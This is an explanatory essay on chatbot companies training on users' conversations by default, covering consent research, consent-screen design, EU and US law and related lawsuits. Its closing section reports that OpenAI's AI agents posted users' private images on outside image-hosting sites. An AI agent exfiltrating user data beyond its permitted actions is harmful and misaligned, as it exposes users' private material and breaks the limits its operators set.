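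A closed collection is safer. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them, collecting 138,231 conversations. The team explained the risks and left out the file with account details. It keeps the chats on secure servers, doesn't share them with anyone and will delete them within three years of the project's end. But other researchers and small developers can't use the chats, so the public benefits only from what the team publishes about them.

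## Whether users know about the setting and choose it

Someone who asks OpenAI for a copy of their ChatGPT history and gives it to researchers has clearly agreed to share it. It is less clear what someone has agreed to if they have used ChatGPT for two years without opening its data controls. People who defend default use think this person is willing, or at least doesn't mind, while people who favour asking first think the person hasn't made a decision. Whether users know about the setting also matters to anyone who wants payment or collective terms, since users can't name a price for data they don't know they are supplying, or strike by switching off a setting they have never heard of.

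### How much a default can change

*Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) reports the classic experiment on defaults and online privacy. The researchers asked people whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. Each person saw a tick box, either empty or already ticked, beside a sentence that began "Notify me" or "Do NOT notify me". Clarip, a privacy software vendor, reproduces the share of each group that ended up agreeing to be notified.

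| Wording beside the box | Box starts empty | Box starts ticked |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | 48.2% | 73.8% |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | 96.3% | 69.2% |

Agreement was 48.2% under a plain opt-in and 96.3% under a plain opt-out, but only about half of that gap comes from the default. With the "Notify me" wording, pre-ticking the box raised agreement by 25.6 percentage points. Switching to the negative wording, while still counting no response as agreement, added another 22.5 points, perhaps because some people misread it.

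Replications also cast some doubt on this well-known result. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, found no evidence of a default effect. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 attempt by the same lead author as mixed.

Apple provides better evidence because it changed a real default for a huge number of people. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, and users can stop apps from asking. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effectively a move from opt-out to opt-in.

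At first, most iPhone users refused to let apps track them. The analytics company Flurry found that about 4% of American users allowed tracking in the early weeks, according to Nieman Lab (2021), while TechRadar's *Barely any iPhone users have agreed to app tracking in iOS 14.5* gave a worldwide figure of 13% after two weeks. Adjust measured 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, as IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* reported, and 38% by early 2026, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report*. AppsFlyer measured higher rates in 2025, with just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK. These companies probably measure different apps, and they may differ in how they count people who have blocked all tracking requests.

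Apple's question isn't neutral, though. Apple asks whether users will allow another company's app to track them, but words the request for its own personalised adverts differently. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the US and UK one of the two prompts at random. Agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt for other companies' apps than with Apple's own. So wording explains some of the refusals, but probably not why a large majority refused in 2021.

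Another reason is status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* attributes higher consent under opt-out rules to this bias. Chatbot users might still refuse less often than iPhone users did, since a better chatbot is more appealing than a better-targeted advert.

None of the large chatbot companies appears to have published the share of its users who have switched training off. That figure would be hard to interpret, because it depends on how many users know about the setting, how many of those object to being included, and how many of the objectors change it. An opt-out rate of 10% could mean that everyone knows about the setting, one in ten objects and all of the objectors act. It could also mean that a quarter know, half of those object and four in five of the objectors act. In the second case,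 half of the users who don't know about the setting might object too.

### What ChatGPT users told researchers

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users from an online panel. It used the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness hasn't agreed to let an employer know about it.

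Of these users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT for health advice, 35% had discussed their finances with it and 27% had used it for mental health support. On average, they doubted that their chats would stay private.

People can describe symptoms to a chatbot to get advice and still mean what they say about privacy, because they have accepted only that use of the information. The survey didn't test whether respondents knew that OpenAI might train on their chats, or how they had set their own controls.

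Tran and colleagues also asked what people would trade for a premium chatbot subscription worth $200 a month. Respondents rated their willingness from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The averages were 24.7 for access to their email, 26.7 for their device and 36.8 for their search history. The average for chatbot history was 61.1, on the willing side, although the paper's abstract describes the results as a uniform refusal to share personal data. When the reward was more personalised answers, the average for chatbot history was similar, at 62.9.

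The exception matters because companies train on chatbot history. It gives some support to the case for payment, since users seem willing to exchange their chats for something valuable. It's weaker evidence for the present default, under which contributors get no such subscription. The question was about giving chatbots access to the history, which many people might take to mean a chatbot that remembers them rather than a company training a model for everyone. Tran and colleagues also added these questions after registering their study plan, so they treat the answers as more tentative.

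Each respondent then judged 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers varied seven details at random, including the recipient, the purpose and whether anyone had asked the user. On average, respondents rated the scenarios 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was training AI models or personalising adverts.

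Consent made a small difference. Ratings were about 4 points lower when users weren't told about the collection than when they were asked beforehand. When users were told but not asked, ratings were only 0.4 points lower, which could easily be chance. Defenders of default use can fairly cite this as a sign that people care more about knowing than about giving permission. But users in those scenarios definitely knew about the collection, and someone who has never changed the setting may not. Respondents weren't keen on sharing even when users were asked first and the chats were anonymised and stripped of personal details before a hospital received them. The estimated rating in that case was still only about 41.

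### Two projects that asked

In Wildemann and Ambach's Swiss experiment, nine in ten participants agreed to donate their chats about ballot initiatives. To test whether the design of the request affected the answer, the researchers randomly assigned people to see a short text with a yes-or-no choice, either alone or with a label, a dashboard, or both. The label, modelled on food labels, described the AI model and its safeguards. The dashboard let people set conditions.

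| Request | Participants | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Short text only | 50 | 90.0% |
| Text and label | 53 | 90.6% |
| Text and dashboard | 45 | 93.3% |
| Text, label and dashboard | 57 | 93.0% |

People with the dashboard felt more in control, rating this 4.84 out of 6 on average against 4.35 for the others, but the differences in donation rates are well within chance. So many people agreed to donate anyway that there was little room for the rate to rise.

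Of the 102 people who used the dashboard, 73.5% were willing to share full conversations, but 67.6% limited the use to academic research and 59.8% wanted their data deleted once the research had served its purpose. People who saw only the yes-or-no question couldn't set such limits, though many presumably wanted similar ones. Chatbot users who leave training on may also accept only some uses of their data, but a single switch doesn't let them specify which.

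The request came from a non-commercial project with a civic purpose, which probably made people more willing to agree. About half the participants were recruited through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts. The researchers simulated the donation and stored no chats, though participants learned this only afterwards. Older people were less likely to agree, which in a real project would affect whose conversations a model learned from.

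Refusals were much more common in a small American project, where 18 of 48 users opted out. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) describes BizChat, a chatbot that the researchers built to help small business owners write business plans and introduced at workshops in Pittsburgh in 2025. A consent screen let users opt in, opt out or learn more. People who opted out could still use the whole tool, and the researchers told them so.

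They were deciding whether researchers could study how they used the tool, not whether a company could train on their conversations. The sample is also so small that the rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half. And business owners may have more to protect than most chatbot users. One told the researchers he used to worry that a lender could turn him down and then give his plan to their own child.

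On the other hand, users had heard about BizChat through workshops or word of mouth, and university researchers were asking, so they had good reason to trust the request. More than a third still refused when doing so was easy and had no penalty. A company that assumed all of them had agreed because few complained would have been wrong about many of them.

### Screens that ask and screens that don't

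Anthropic's 2025 pop-up for existing users had a big black "Accept" button for the new terms. The switch that allowed training on their conversations was below it in smaller type, and was already on. Users who wanted to refuse training had to notice the switch, turn it off and then press "Accept". Some users complained that they couldn't tell what they were accepting.

This was better than relying on silence, because users had to respond to the screen that showed the switch. But it was much like Johnson and colleagues' pre-ticked "Notify me" box. The quickest way past the screen also gave permission, so people who wanted to help and people who wanted to get back to work would have pressed the same button.

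People can misunderstand a setting even when it is off by default. In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a public link to a conversation could tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", and a line beneath it explained that the chat could appear in web searches. The software developer Simon Willison noted that people had still exposed extremely private conversations, and that some commentators couldn't see how anyone had been confused. *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025) quotes a press report that OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". OpenAI later withdrew the option because people were sharing things by accident. An opt-in rule for training could fail in the same way if the company didn't check what people thought they were agreeing to.

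Users who want to refuse also have to find the right control. Until 2024, ChatGPT users who switched training off in the app lost their chat history. They could avoid this by filing a request on OpenAI's privacy portal, but OpenAI didn't promote that option, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*. Some users may therefore have left training on only to keep their chat history.

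OpenAI has since separated the two settings, but other controls remain scattered. Notebookcheck counted six more places that a privacy-conscious ChatGPT user should check after switching training off, since the switch doesn't affect memories, connected apps or safety checks. On Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity wrote in the thread *How can I completely opt out of the use of my data* that they had to agree to data use when installing the tool and then couldn't find the promised opt-out. Another user replied that it was the setting called "Telemetry", a word for data about how software is running, which may be right but is a name few people would think to look for.

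News outlets partly make up for this. For example, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, September 2026) explained how to opt out on the most popular chatbots. Such guides mostly reach people who follow AI news, and they are needed only because the products don't make the choice obvious.

### Reports that the switch turned itself back on

*ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an unsigned article on the website The AI Downside, describes two complaints about ChatGPT's training controls that spread in September 2026.

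The first was about the two ways of opting out, the switch in the app and the form on the privacy portal. The developer Edoardo Contente argued that offering both suggested that OpenAI might still train on the chats of someone who had used only one. Thomas Sottiaux, replying for OpenAI, called this "flatly false" and said the two were independent ways to opt out. According to OpenAI's documentation, either is enough.

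The second, more serious complaint came from a user on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who wrote that they had turned the switch off, noted when, and later found it on again. Others reported the same, including one who had switched it off only the week before and one who found it on after renewing a subscription and updating the app. But several users, notably in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

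An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but didn't explain the reports. Sottiaux's answer doesn't explain them either, because it was about the two opt-outs. There is no evidence that OpenAI reversed anyone's choice on purpose. The AI Downside suggests that the setting may not survive some updates or changes of plan, and it is also possible that some people misremembered or had more than one account. Users of X made the same complaint about its setting for training the chatbot Grok, according to The Deep Dive's *Is X Not Letting Users Opt Out of AI Training?*

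These anecdotes can't show how often the setting changes by itself, if it ever does. But if even some of them are accurate, a user whose setting is on may have already refused to let their conversations be used for training. OpenAI could largely settle the question by giving users a dated record of every change to the setting and emailing them whenever it changed.

### What an untouched setting shows

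A user who knows about the setting, understands it and leaves it on probably doesn't object strongly. But nobody has published how many users know about it, so the current default doesn't show that most of them have agreed to training, whether or not their silence legally counts as consent.

It also doesn't show that they secretly object. Willis writes in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* that most consumers oppose online tracking but also want many of the benefits it can bring. Chatbot users may be just as torn about training. Willis also notes that policymakers who rely on defaults assume people with weak or conflicting preferences will tend to keep whichever default they are given. If that assumption is right, the company decides for these users when it chooses the default.

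A developer could measure how much of the apparent agreement comes from the default by randomly assigning new users to one of three sign-up screens. The first would have training switched on, the second would have it switched off, and the third would ask users to choose between two equally prominent buttons, with neither selected in advance. All three would use the same words to explain that staff may read some chats, how long the company keeps them, and what happens when someone rates an answer. Users who refused would keep every feature.

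Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 92% of people allowed training on the first screen, 12% on the second and 50% on the third. The default would then account for much of the apparent agreement, and a company that cited its 92% would largely be reporting the effect of its own design. If the figures were 92%, 80% and 88%, defenders of default use would have a strong case that silence roughly matches what people want.

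The wording would need testing too, given what Baviskar and colleagues found, so half of each group could see a version that began with the benefits and the other half one that began with the risks. A short quiz would show whether people had understood the screen. Asking for their consent again a month later, when they had real conversations to think about, would show whether they still agreed. Letting some users allow one purpose and refuse another, as the Swiss dashboard did, would also help, because people may accept safety research but not the training of a commercial product.

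Some people would still be undecided, and forcing them to choose might produce answers that meant little. The third screen could let them postpone the decision. The experiment would then show how many people were undecided, but it couldn't determine what to do with their chats in the meantime.

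## What European and American law requires

Under European law, a user who has never touched the training setting hasn't consented to training. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a free, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, given through a statement or another clear action. Its preamble rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes as consent. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in 2019, when it held that a pre-ticked box did not give Planet49, a lottery website, consent to set cookies.

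Companies that train on chats by default therefore need a justification other than consent, which is one of six grounds the GDPR lists for using personal data. A company may also use data when it needs to do so to carry out a contract, which covers reading a hospital bill so a chatbot can draft a letter about it. But the European Data Protection Board, on which the EU's national regulators sit, has written that this ground doesn't generally cover improving a service, because the company can provide the service without improving it. That leaves legitimate interest, the ground GitHub relies on in Europe.

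A company that relies on consent can't train on a user's conversations until the user agrees, and it must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. A company that relies on legitimate interest must decide before it starts that its interests outweigh the user's, and a user who doesn't want their conversations used then has to object. The company must tell users which interest it is pursuing and be able to defend its decision to a regulator.

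### The three steps, applied to one chat

The European Data Protection Board explained how legitimate interest applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. A company must have a legitimate interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The Board left national regulators to apply these conditions case by case.

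If a company wants to train its next chatbot on the conversation about the hospital bill, its interest in doing so must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. One example from the Board is developing a conversational agent to assist users, and the Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify. A chatbot company will nearly always pass this step if it states a more precise interest than improving its services.

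Necessity is harder to show. The company has to ask whether training on the chat would serve its purpose and whether something less intrusive would work as well. It could find out by training one version of a model on conversations from volunteers and annotators and another on everyone's, then comparing the two. If the first did just as well, the company would not need chats from people who never agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic tell users that their chats improve the models, but their help pages include no such comparison. The necessity test also limits how much of each chat a company may use. A model might learn from the user's complaint that the draft named the wrong insurer, but training does not require the patient's name or the date of the operation.

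The last step is to balance the company's interest against the user's. It counts in the company's favour that it strips out names, mixes the chat with millions of others and lets the user opt out. It counts in the user's favour that the chat is private and concerns an illness, which the user had to describe to get a useful letter. If the bill belongs to the user's mother, her interests count too, even though she never saw a notice or an opt-out setting.

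Much depends on what users can reasonably expect. The Board tells regulators to consider the service, the person's relationship with the company and the context in which the company collected the data. It adds that a company can't create an expectation merely by publishing the required information. The missing evidence on whether users know their chats can train a model therefore has some legal importance. If a regulator found that most didn't know, the company's case would be weaker, however complete its privacy policy.

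In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice also doubted that the aim of improving a product could outweigh the rights of users whose data is collected, particularly when the user is a child. That case concerned data on what Facebook users did on other websites and apps, whereas a chatbot company may use only what people typed into its own product. But the Court's doubts also rested on the scale of the collection and on what users could expect, which are problems for chatbots too.

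The Board suggests safeguards that can improve a company's position, including masking personal details, waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. Such an opt-out goes further than the GDPR's general right to object in Article 21. Under that article, a person must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds that override those reasons. ChatGPT's training switch is also more generous than Article 21, because users don't have to give reasons.

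OpenAI and Anthropic's rule that rating a conversation lets them train on all of it, even if the user has opted out, looks much weaker under this test. Pressing thumbs-down probably isn't valid consent under the GDPR unless the user knew it would allow this. The companies could rely on legitimate interest instead, but they would have to argue that their interest outweighs that of a user who has already refused training.

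### Health, religion and other protected information

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of some kinds of information, including data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, union membership and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but legitimate interest isn't. Another exception covers information that a person has clearly made public, which might include a post on an open Facebook page but not a private chat about a diagnosis.

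Read literally, this means a company can't train on the diagnosis in the hospital bill unless the patient has explicitly agreed. Filtering helps, but it will miss some details. The Court of Justice held in the Meta case that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Nearly half of the American ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues had asked it for health advice. If Europeans are similar, a strict regulator could object to most large collections of chats.

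The European Data Protection Board did not analyze Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of sensitive data such as health information, in its 2024 opinion on AI models. This is the largest gap in the legal case for training on users' conversations by default in Europe, and it explains why developers want a new exception.

### What regulators have accepted so far

European regulators used to be stricter about consent, as Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, recounts in an opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In 2019, the British and Hamburg regulators held that a company had to ask users before reusing data from its own service to train AI. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, accepted an opt-out for training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, after Meta agreed to a clearer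 notice, an easier objection form and more time to use it. Two days later a Cologne court refused to stop the training, and the Hamburg regulator dropped its own challenge. In September 2025, the British regulator let LinkedIn go ahead on similar terms.

The Dutch regulator raised serious concerns about LinkedIn's plans and said it was still undecided whether the plans complied with the GDPR. But Moerel concludes that European regulators more or less agree that a service can train on its users' content if it offers an opt-out and suitable safeguards.

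That is a fair summary of the decisions on social media, but it may not apply to chatbots. Someone who posts on a public Instagram account expects strangers to read the post, while someone who asks a chatbot about a debt doesn't expect strangers to read the question. The second step might favour chatbot companies a little, since they can't get such conversations from the open web, but the balancing step favours their users much more.

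The most direct confrontation over chats was in Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding clearer information and a way for Europeans to object to training. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had failed to report a data breach and had no proper age checks.

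OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. Even before the annulment, the case had limited value as a precedent for today's rules, because it concerned a time when OpenAI hadn't settled on any legal ground. OpenAI had meanwhile set up its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Garante passed the file to the Irish regulator, which is now mainly responsible for deciding whether OpenAI's opt-out is enough.

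### Two versions of a new European rule

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle whether companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Article 88c of its proposed Digital Omnibus would state that they may, provided they apply extra safeguards and give everyone an unconditional right to object.

The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, answered in February 2026 in Joint Opinion 2/2026. They considered a special article unnecessary because the Board had already accepted that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest. Their sharpest criticism was of a separate proposal to change the definition of personal data. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this would "significantly narrow the concept" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

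By September 2026, member states had removed the AI article from their working text. In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), industry groups called the removal one of the most consequential departures from the Commission's plan. Later that month, a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the Council of the EU, brought the idea back as Article 88bis. Education unions objected in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the article would let technology companies train AI on data from students and teachers.

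Ambassadors discussed the package on 7 October without adopting it and agreed on a revised text on 21 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The 179-page mandate is the Council's position for negotiations with the European Parliament. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains what Article 88bis would do. The table compares it with the Commission's version and with current law.

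| | GDPR today | Commission, Article 88c | Council, Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for training | Legitimate interest, if the company passes the three steps | Names legitimate interest for AI; the balancing step stays | The same |
| Right to object | The person gives reasons from their own situation; the company may continue on compelling grounds | Unconditional, with no reasons needed | Refers to the existing right in Article 21, and applies it whatever ground the company uses |
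| Safeguards | General duties | Extra duties, including using less data and telling people more | Refers to existing duties |
| Health and similar data | Explicit consent or another exception | New exception for leftover data that the company tried to keep out | Similar exception for incidental data; the company deletes what it finds or, if it can't, keeps it out of answers and away from third parties |

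The biggest difference for chatbot users is in the right to object. The Commission's version would have let them refuse without giving a reason, while under the Council's a company could in principle ask for one and might then reject the objection. Extending Article 21 to every legal ground adds little for these users, because the right already applies when a company relies on legitimate interest.

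The large chatbot companies already let people refuse training without giving a reason, and removing that choice would weaken the companies' position in the balancing step. But under the Council's text, users would depend on the companies and regulators to keep the option available. ICLE's argument that an unconditional right to object would protect people applies to the Commission's proposal, not to the text member states have agreed.

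Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy group noyb, called the Council's text "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026). According to noyb, the text would automatically make training lawful, even on chats people typed years ago, and AI companies' interests would generally prevail over users' rights. Noyb also says the Council's safeguards add nothing, because Articles 21 and 24 would apply even if the new article didn't mention them.

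Noyb is right about the safeguards, at least for companies relying on legitimate interest, but it goes too far in calling the training automatically lawful. Cornelißen notes that the company would still have to balance its interests against those of the people concerned, because the new article relies on the existing legitimate interest ground, which includes that step. Still, a judge might well give more weight to an interest that legislators had specifically named.

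Supporters value Article 88c mainly for the certainty it would bring. IVSZ says it would give Europe's AI developers the clear legal basis they need. ICLE's blog, Truth on the Market, had recommended both the article and the exception for sensitive data (*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). An Irish minister quoted by White says the package as a whole will lower compliance costs and help innovation. For data from a company's own users, Moerel thinks an opt-out makes sense, but she sees the proposal as merely confirming what regulators already accept.

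The exception for sensitive data would change more. A company that tried to filter out mentions of illness, but missed a few, could lawfully train on the conversations without asking users for consent. The exception would less clearly help a company that wanted to make its chatbot better at medical questions, because it would be choosing conversations for their health content, which is hard to call incidental.

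*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb says Germany supported it. According to Cornelißen, Germany's main criticism was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly. Rudl also reports German objections about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Germany's vote is therefore weak evidence of its view on AI training. Parliament, where Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments, is expected to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text, and the existing GDPR applies until they do.

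### What a click means in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. An adult's legal position depends mostly on the terms of service, consumer protection law and the state where they live.

Users can be bound by a website's terms without having read them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something, such as clicking a button, that clearly shows agreement. A link in tiny grey type may not be conspicuous enough. If a sentence beside a "Continue" button plainly says that clicking accepts the terms, with an obvious link to them, the user will usually have agreed to everything in them that is otherwise lawful.

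American contract law sets a much lower standard for consent than European law. One click can cover payment, liability and training together, whereas the GDPR requires agreement to a specific use. A company can also write the opt-out into the terms, so a person who accepts them and never opens the settings has legally agreed to training.

Companies have less freedom to change the terms later. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted a new contract on its website without telling an existing customer, who kept using the service. The Ninth Circuit held that he wasn't bound by it, since customers don't have to keep checking a website for new terms. A company therefore has to actually notify users of a change, and their continued use can then count as acceptance.

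Anthropic's 2025 change would probably satisfy this rule, because existing users had to press "Accept" before they could continue. The training switch was pre-set, which makes their acceptance weaker evidence of what they prefer, but this would matter less to a court deciding whether they saw the terms. GitHub's position depends more on how it delivered its notice, because it began collecting data from people who had never responded.

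### Quiet changes and deleted models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law. In February 2024, it warned in a post on its website that a company might break the law if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

The warning drew on earlier cases. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. In 2023 the agency took similar action against Vitagene, a genetic testing company that had retroactively changed its data-sharing policy.

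The post is not a binding rule, and it doesn't forbid opt-out training. A company avoids most of the problem if it announces the change and applies it only to new chats, as Anthropic largely did. The law is stricter about broken promises. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. If ChatGPT's training switch did come back on without some users' input, and OpenAI then trained on their chats, OpenAI could not use a software bug as a defence.

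A default can also be unfair without being deceptive. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show that the default causes substantial harm, that people can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Companies can argue that users can avoid the harm by opting out, so the FTC would need evidence that people couldn't find or understand the opt-out. Users can't sue under this part of the law because only the FTC can enforce it.

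In several settlements, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched it on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, and they couldn't turn it off. The company also used users' photos to develop face recognition technology. The 2021 settlement required it to destroy the models and algorithms built with those photos. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

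Deleting the model removes the reason for taking the data. Deleting a large chatbot would also be a drastic penalty, since the company would lose a model that was expensive to train, mostly on other material, and its users would lose the product. Both companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC can impose deletion on an unwilling company. According to the Board's 2024 opinion, European regulators can also order a developer to erase unlawfully used data, or even the model itself, if that is proportionate. A developer facing either threat would have good reason to keep disputed chats in a separate dataset, so that it could retrain a small part of the model rather than start again.

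### California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents more control over their personal data than most Americans have. They can ask a large company what data it holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and stop the company from selling it. They have no general right to stop a company from training its own models on that data. A "sale" means passing data to someone else in return for something of value, so the right to stop sales doesn't cover a developer that doesn't pass the chats to anyone else.

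The Act requires a company's use of the data it collects to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Under the regulations, much depends on what an average consumer would expect, and a company needs consent for uses that go beyond those expectations. A user could argue that nobody expects a letter about a hospital bill to become training material. The company would answer that it disclosed the practice when the user signed up. This resembles the European dispute over expectations, except that an adult generally can't take it to court, because the Act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches and leaves the rest to the state.

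Residents can also tell a company to limit its use of their sensitive information, including health data. But the regulations make an exception for improving the company's own service, so the right may not prevent training.

Since 2025 the Act has also specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it, which suggests the right to delete could extend to a trained model. The legislature didn't explain how a company would remove one person's information from a model trained on millions of chats.

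The Act also lets a company pay people for their personal information or charge them a different price, but the price difference must be reasonably related to the data's value to the company. People must opt in to such a scheme and be able to leave at any time. A chatbot company that raised its price by $10 and then took $10 off for users who allowed training would probably have to show that $10 was a reasonable estimate of the value of their chats, which would make it harder to present a penalty for refusing as a discount.

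### Doe v. OpenAI

A lawsuit filed on 13 October 2026 challenges OpenAI's terms on the ground that children can't make contracts as freely as adults. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), a Hawaii mother is suing in federal court in California on behalf of her two children, aged 12 and 16. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged children to reveal details about their health, families and relationships, and that OpenAI trained its models on those details without parents' valid consent. The daughter first asked ChatGPT about dinner and homework, then shared selfies because she was worried about acne, according to Maxwell's *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data* (2026).

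No court had ruled on these allegations when Bot Mutiny reported the filing the next day, and OpenAI had not yet answered in court.

OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 and require those under 18 to have a parent's permission. The complaint says that OpenAI never contacts the parents and that a child only has to give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue". It relies on a California statute under which a minor's statement that a parent has agreed doesn't count as the parent's consent. It also cites section 6701 of the state's Family Code, which bars minors from delegating power and from making contracts about personal property they don't immediately possess or control.

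Most contracts with minors in California are valid until the minor cancels them, but a contract that falls under section 6701 is void from the start. If the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI's terms fall under that section, minors would not have had to cancel them, and OpenAI couldn't use the arbitration clause in the terms to keep the case out of court. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the US who accepted the terms while under 18 and then used ChatGPT, from November 2022 onwards, whatever age they gave.

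An earlier case suggests that applying these laws to an AI company is less "straightforward" than the complaint claims. Minors sued Facebook for showing their names and pictures in adverts and argued that section 6701 made its terms void. A federal judge in San Francisco disagreed, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2015. The new plaintiffs will have to show that handing over private conversations differs from letting a social network use a profile picture. They may have a better chance with the parental consent statute, because OpenAI's own terms call for that consent.

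The Doe plaintiffs' claim for money is based on unjust enrichment, the principle that a person shouldn't unfairly keep a benefit gained at someone else's expense. Courts usually reject such claims when a valid contract covers the same matter, which gives the plaintiffs another reason to challenge the terms. Corley dismissed such a claim in the reCAPTCHA case, but in 2020 the Ninth Circuit let Facebook users seek profits the company had allegedly made by tracking them on other websites, even though the users hadn't lost any money. That decision gives the Doe plaintiffs a stronger starting point than Rojas-Lozano had.

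The plaintiffs are asking for a share of OpenAI, or its cash value, in proportion to the number of tokens each child typed. The complaint compares OpenAI to a thief who makes wine from stolen grapes and has to pay for the wine. In that comparison, the children's chats are the main ingredient, but a chatbot also learns from web text, annotators' work and adults' conversations, and needs enormous computing power. The court would therefore have to decide how much of the company's value came from children's chats. Counting tokens would be simple, but a child would earn as much for pasting in a school essay as for writing an explanation of the same length about why an answer was wrong.

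Eight states sued OpenAI the day after the Doe filing, mainly over the safety of its products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also allege the company collected and used children's data without proper consent. OpenAI disputes the states' allegations and points to the protections in its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Adults have also sued, in a proposed class action over outside reviewers reading their chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

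Adults can't use the Doe plaintiffs' main argument. An adult who clicked "Continue" is probably bound by the contract, including its arbitration clause, and would have to show that OpenAI hid or misdescribed what it did with their conversations.

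## What users stand to lose

The claim that training on conversations by default burdens users very little is hardest to defend for someone who has uploaded a photo of a rash, described a client's lawsuit or typed half of an unpublished proof.

### Leaked images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside image-hosting sites. The images came from OpenAI's internal training and testing data, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, company discloses new security incidents* (Mills, 2026). The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the address to see an image. OpenAI worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images, but some were still online at the time of the disclosure.

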